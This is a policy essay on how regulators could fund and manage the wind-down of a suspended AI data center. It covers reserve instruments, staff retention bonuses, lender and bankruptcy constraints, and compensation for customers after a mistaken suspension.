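The full reserve should be in place before the site opens, not built up gradually, because a regulator might suspend a data center in its first month. When the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant shut in December 2014, about 17 years before its license was due to expire, its owner planned to put off most of the dismantling for decades while the fund grew. An ambulance service that relies on a suspended data center can't wait for a fund to grow.

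Some local governments have begun to require similar security from data centers. Columbia Law School describes an ordinance in Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, that gives owners twelve months to dismantle a disused data center and requires bonds to pay for the work. The bonds cover the removal of cables and hazardous materials, so an operator could comply fully and still have no money to pay the engineers who keep the hospital's records online.

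### Five ways to secure $55 million

The yearly costs in this table are rough estimates that assume the operator borrows at 11%. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) describes a $7.5 billion loan to the cloud company CoreWeave at that average rate.

| Method | Yearly cost | If the operator fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | $3.9 million, if the fund earns 4% | The trustee still has the money | Ties up cash |
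| Letter of credit | $0.8 million, at a fee of 1.5% | The bank still has to pay | The bank may refuse to renew it |
| Insurance | No known price | The insurer may pay, perhaps after a dispute | Policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing |
| Parent guarantee | Close to nothing | Depends on the parent | The same scandal may ruin both |
| Industry levy | $0.6 million, if one site in 100 needs the money each year | The shared fund pays | Several suspensions at once could empty it |

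Insurance looks like the weakest option. An ordinary business interruption policy usually pays only after physical damage, and a suspended facility may be undamaged. An insurer might sell special cover, but it would want to investigate before paying, and staff need their wages on time.

Parent guarantees are already common in this industry. According to Quinn Emanuel, Google has promised to pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, can't pay for data centers it rents. Google has the money to keep that promise, but a guarantee from a holding company whose only business is the suspended site is worth almost nothing.

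The best combination is probably a letter of credit for each site, with a smaller industry levy to cover overruns. The regulator should be able to draw the money by written notice. It should also be able to draw if the bank declines to renew the letter and the operator hasn't found a replacement 60 days before it expires. The levy could be lower for operators that pass their live tests, much like the deposit insurance discount the FDIC has proposed for banks. If an operator reopens, the regulator would recover what it spent from that operator, as ICANN does.

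### Keeping the engineers

A reserve does little good if the people who understand the cooling system have left. They have good reason to leave, because the company may never reopen and other data centers are hiring. At 2e2, the administrators told customers they were trying to keep the data center staff, but The Register's sources said only four were left. Daisy later promised to keep 150 staff, which suggests that the sources were wrong or were counting a smaller team. Customers couldn't tell whether anyone was still looking after their servers.

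The plan should list perhaps 40 people the site can't do without and give them signed retention agreements in advance. Bonuses worth half their pay for three months would cost about $1 million in total, or 2% of the reserve. Part of each bonus should depend on finishing specific tasks, such as handing over the dispatch system. If the bonus depended only on how many weeks engineers stayed, they would have a reason to work slowly.

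Wages should come from the reserve, through a payroll company whose systems don't run on the suspended site, because staff may not believe a promise to pay them from an employer that has just lost its revenue. They may also worry about prosecution if the operator falsified records. The regulator could confirm in writing that following its instructions during the wind-down won't count against them, without excusing anything they did before.

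Retention agreements are harder to make once a company has filed for bankruptcy in the US. The law then sharply limits retention bonuses for senior managers, and a court may have to approve bonuses for other staff.

### Suppliers, lenders and the bankruptcy court

Lenders may have a claim on the chips. CoreWeave, for example, borrowed against its GPUs and customer contracts. Both could lose value during a suspension, because idle chips age and customers leave. The suspension may also count as a default under the loan. In the United States, a lender can then usually repossess the equipment without going to court, if it does so peacefully. The lender could remove servers that a clinic is still using, along with disks that hold evidence.

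The company that owns the site may have no other assets. For example, according to Quinn Emanuel, Meta's planned Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs to a company created for the project. That company borrowed about $27 billion, and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of it and Meta 20%. If the license holder is a company like this, it might be unable to pay a fine or a repayment order, so the regulator should require a letter of credit or a guarantee from whoever controls the site.

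Leased equipment causes similar trouble on a smaller scale. A source told The Register that 2e2's servers were leased from HP, so a customer who wanted to take one would have had to establish who owned it and then take over the lease, which the source called "no small task".

A license condition could require lenders and leasing companies to agree to leave the equipment in place for 120 days. In return, they could get prompt notice of any suspension and the right to propose a new operator, subject to the regulator's approval. Lenders may like that right, since a working site is worth more than the used chips alone.

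If the operator files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most creditors from suing it or seizing its property. The stay has an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the suspension would probably remain in force, although the regulator couldn't simply collect a fine. This is an inference from general bankruptcy law, because no court has dealt with a compute license.

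Bankruptcy also limits what the regulator can do. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC couldn't cancel the wireless licenses of NextWave, a bankrupt phone company, only because it had missed payments on them. A compute regulator that wants to revoke a bankrupt operator's license should therefore rely on the safety violation, not an unpaid bill.

An older case, *Midlantic* (1986), may help customers. The Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee can't abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The property in that case included contaminated oil. A court might not treat abandoned patient records the same way, so a compute law should explicitly prohibit anyone from abandoning them.

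Supplier contracts are another gap. Bankruptcy law overrides many clauses that let a supplier end a contract because its customer is insolvent. But it may not override a clause that ends the contract when a regulator suspends the site, and it usually can't revive a contract that ended before the bankruptcy filing. So the license terms have to bind suppliers in advance.

The reserve also has to remain separate from the operator's ordinary bank account. If a lender has a claim on that account, a bankrupt operator can't spend the money without the lender's consent or the court's permission. The regulator can normally draw on a letter of credit despite the bankruptcy stay, because the bank pays from its own funds.

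### If the suspension was a mistake

Suppose the regulator suspends the example site over a suspected hidden training run, and an inquiry finds six weeks later that the power readings came from a faulty meter. By then some customers have moved, a few small companies have closed, and the operator has lost weeks of revenue.

Businesses that lose money in a compute suspension might get nothing from the government under current US law. In March 1989 the Food and Drug Administration held up Chilean fruit after its laboratory reported cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers sued for their losses, arguing that the laboratory had been negligent. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995) because the law protects the government from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgment. The same protection would probably cover a compute suspension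 unless Congress wrote a different rule.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving these losses with the operator, because a regulator that faces a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars may hesitate to suspend a facility while an attack spreads. At $5 per GPU-hour, the lost rent on 40,000 GPUs alone would be $432 million over 90 days.

But making customers bear the loss is hard to defend, and whether the regulator was right has little to do with it. A payroll company is equally innocent if the training run was real. It therefore makes sense to pay customers in both cases, and to let the result of the inquiry decide only who reimburses the fund:

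- If the suspension was justified, the operator pays.
- If the regulator ignored evidence or broke its own rules, the government pays from its general budget. Taking the money from the regulator would leave it with fewer inspectors.
- If the order was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong, the industry levy and the government could split the cost.

The payments should cover the direct costs of moving, such as engineers' time, running two systems at once and higher rent. If customers had been paying $5 per GPU-hour and had to replace the 15,000 live GPUs at $6.53, the extra rent would be about $50 million over 90 days. That is nearly as much as the whole reserve, so the fund would need separate money for it. Lost profits are harder to prove and could be many times larger, but customers could buy their own insurance against them.

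The operator has a weaker claim than its customers, because accepting some risk of suspension is part of holding a license. After a mistaken order, it should at least get back what it spent on the wind-down. Also paying its lost profits would be fairer to its owners, but could make the regulator too cautious. Paying them up to a cap, perhaps the interest and rent the operator had to pay while the site was closed, would keep a solvent company from failing because of somebody else's error.

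Customers also need the money quickly, because the small companies that need it most may close before the inquiry ends. The fund could pay each customer a fixed amount within 14 days, based on what they normally spend at the site, and settle the rest later.
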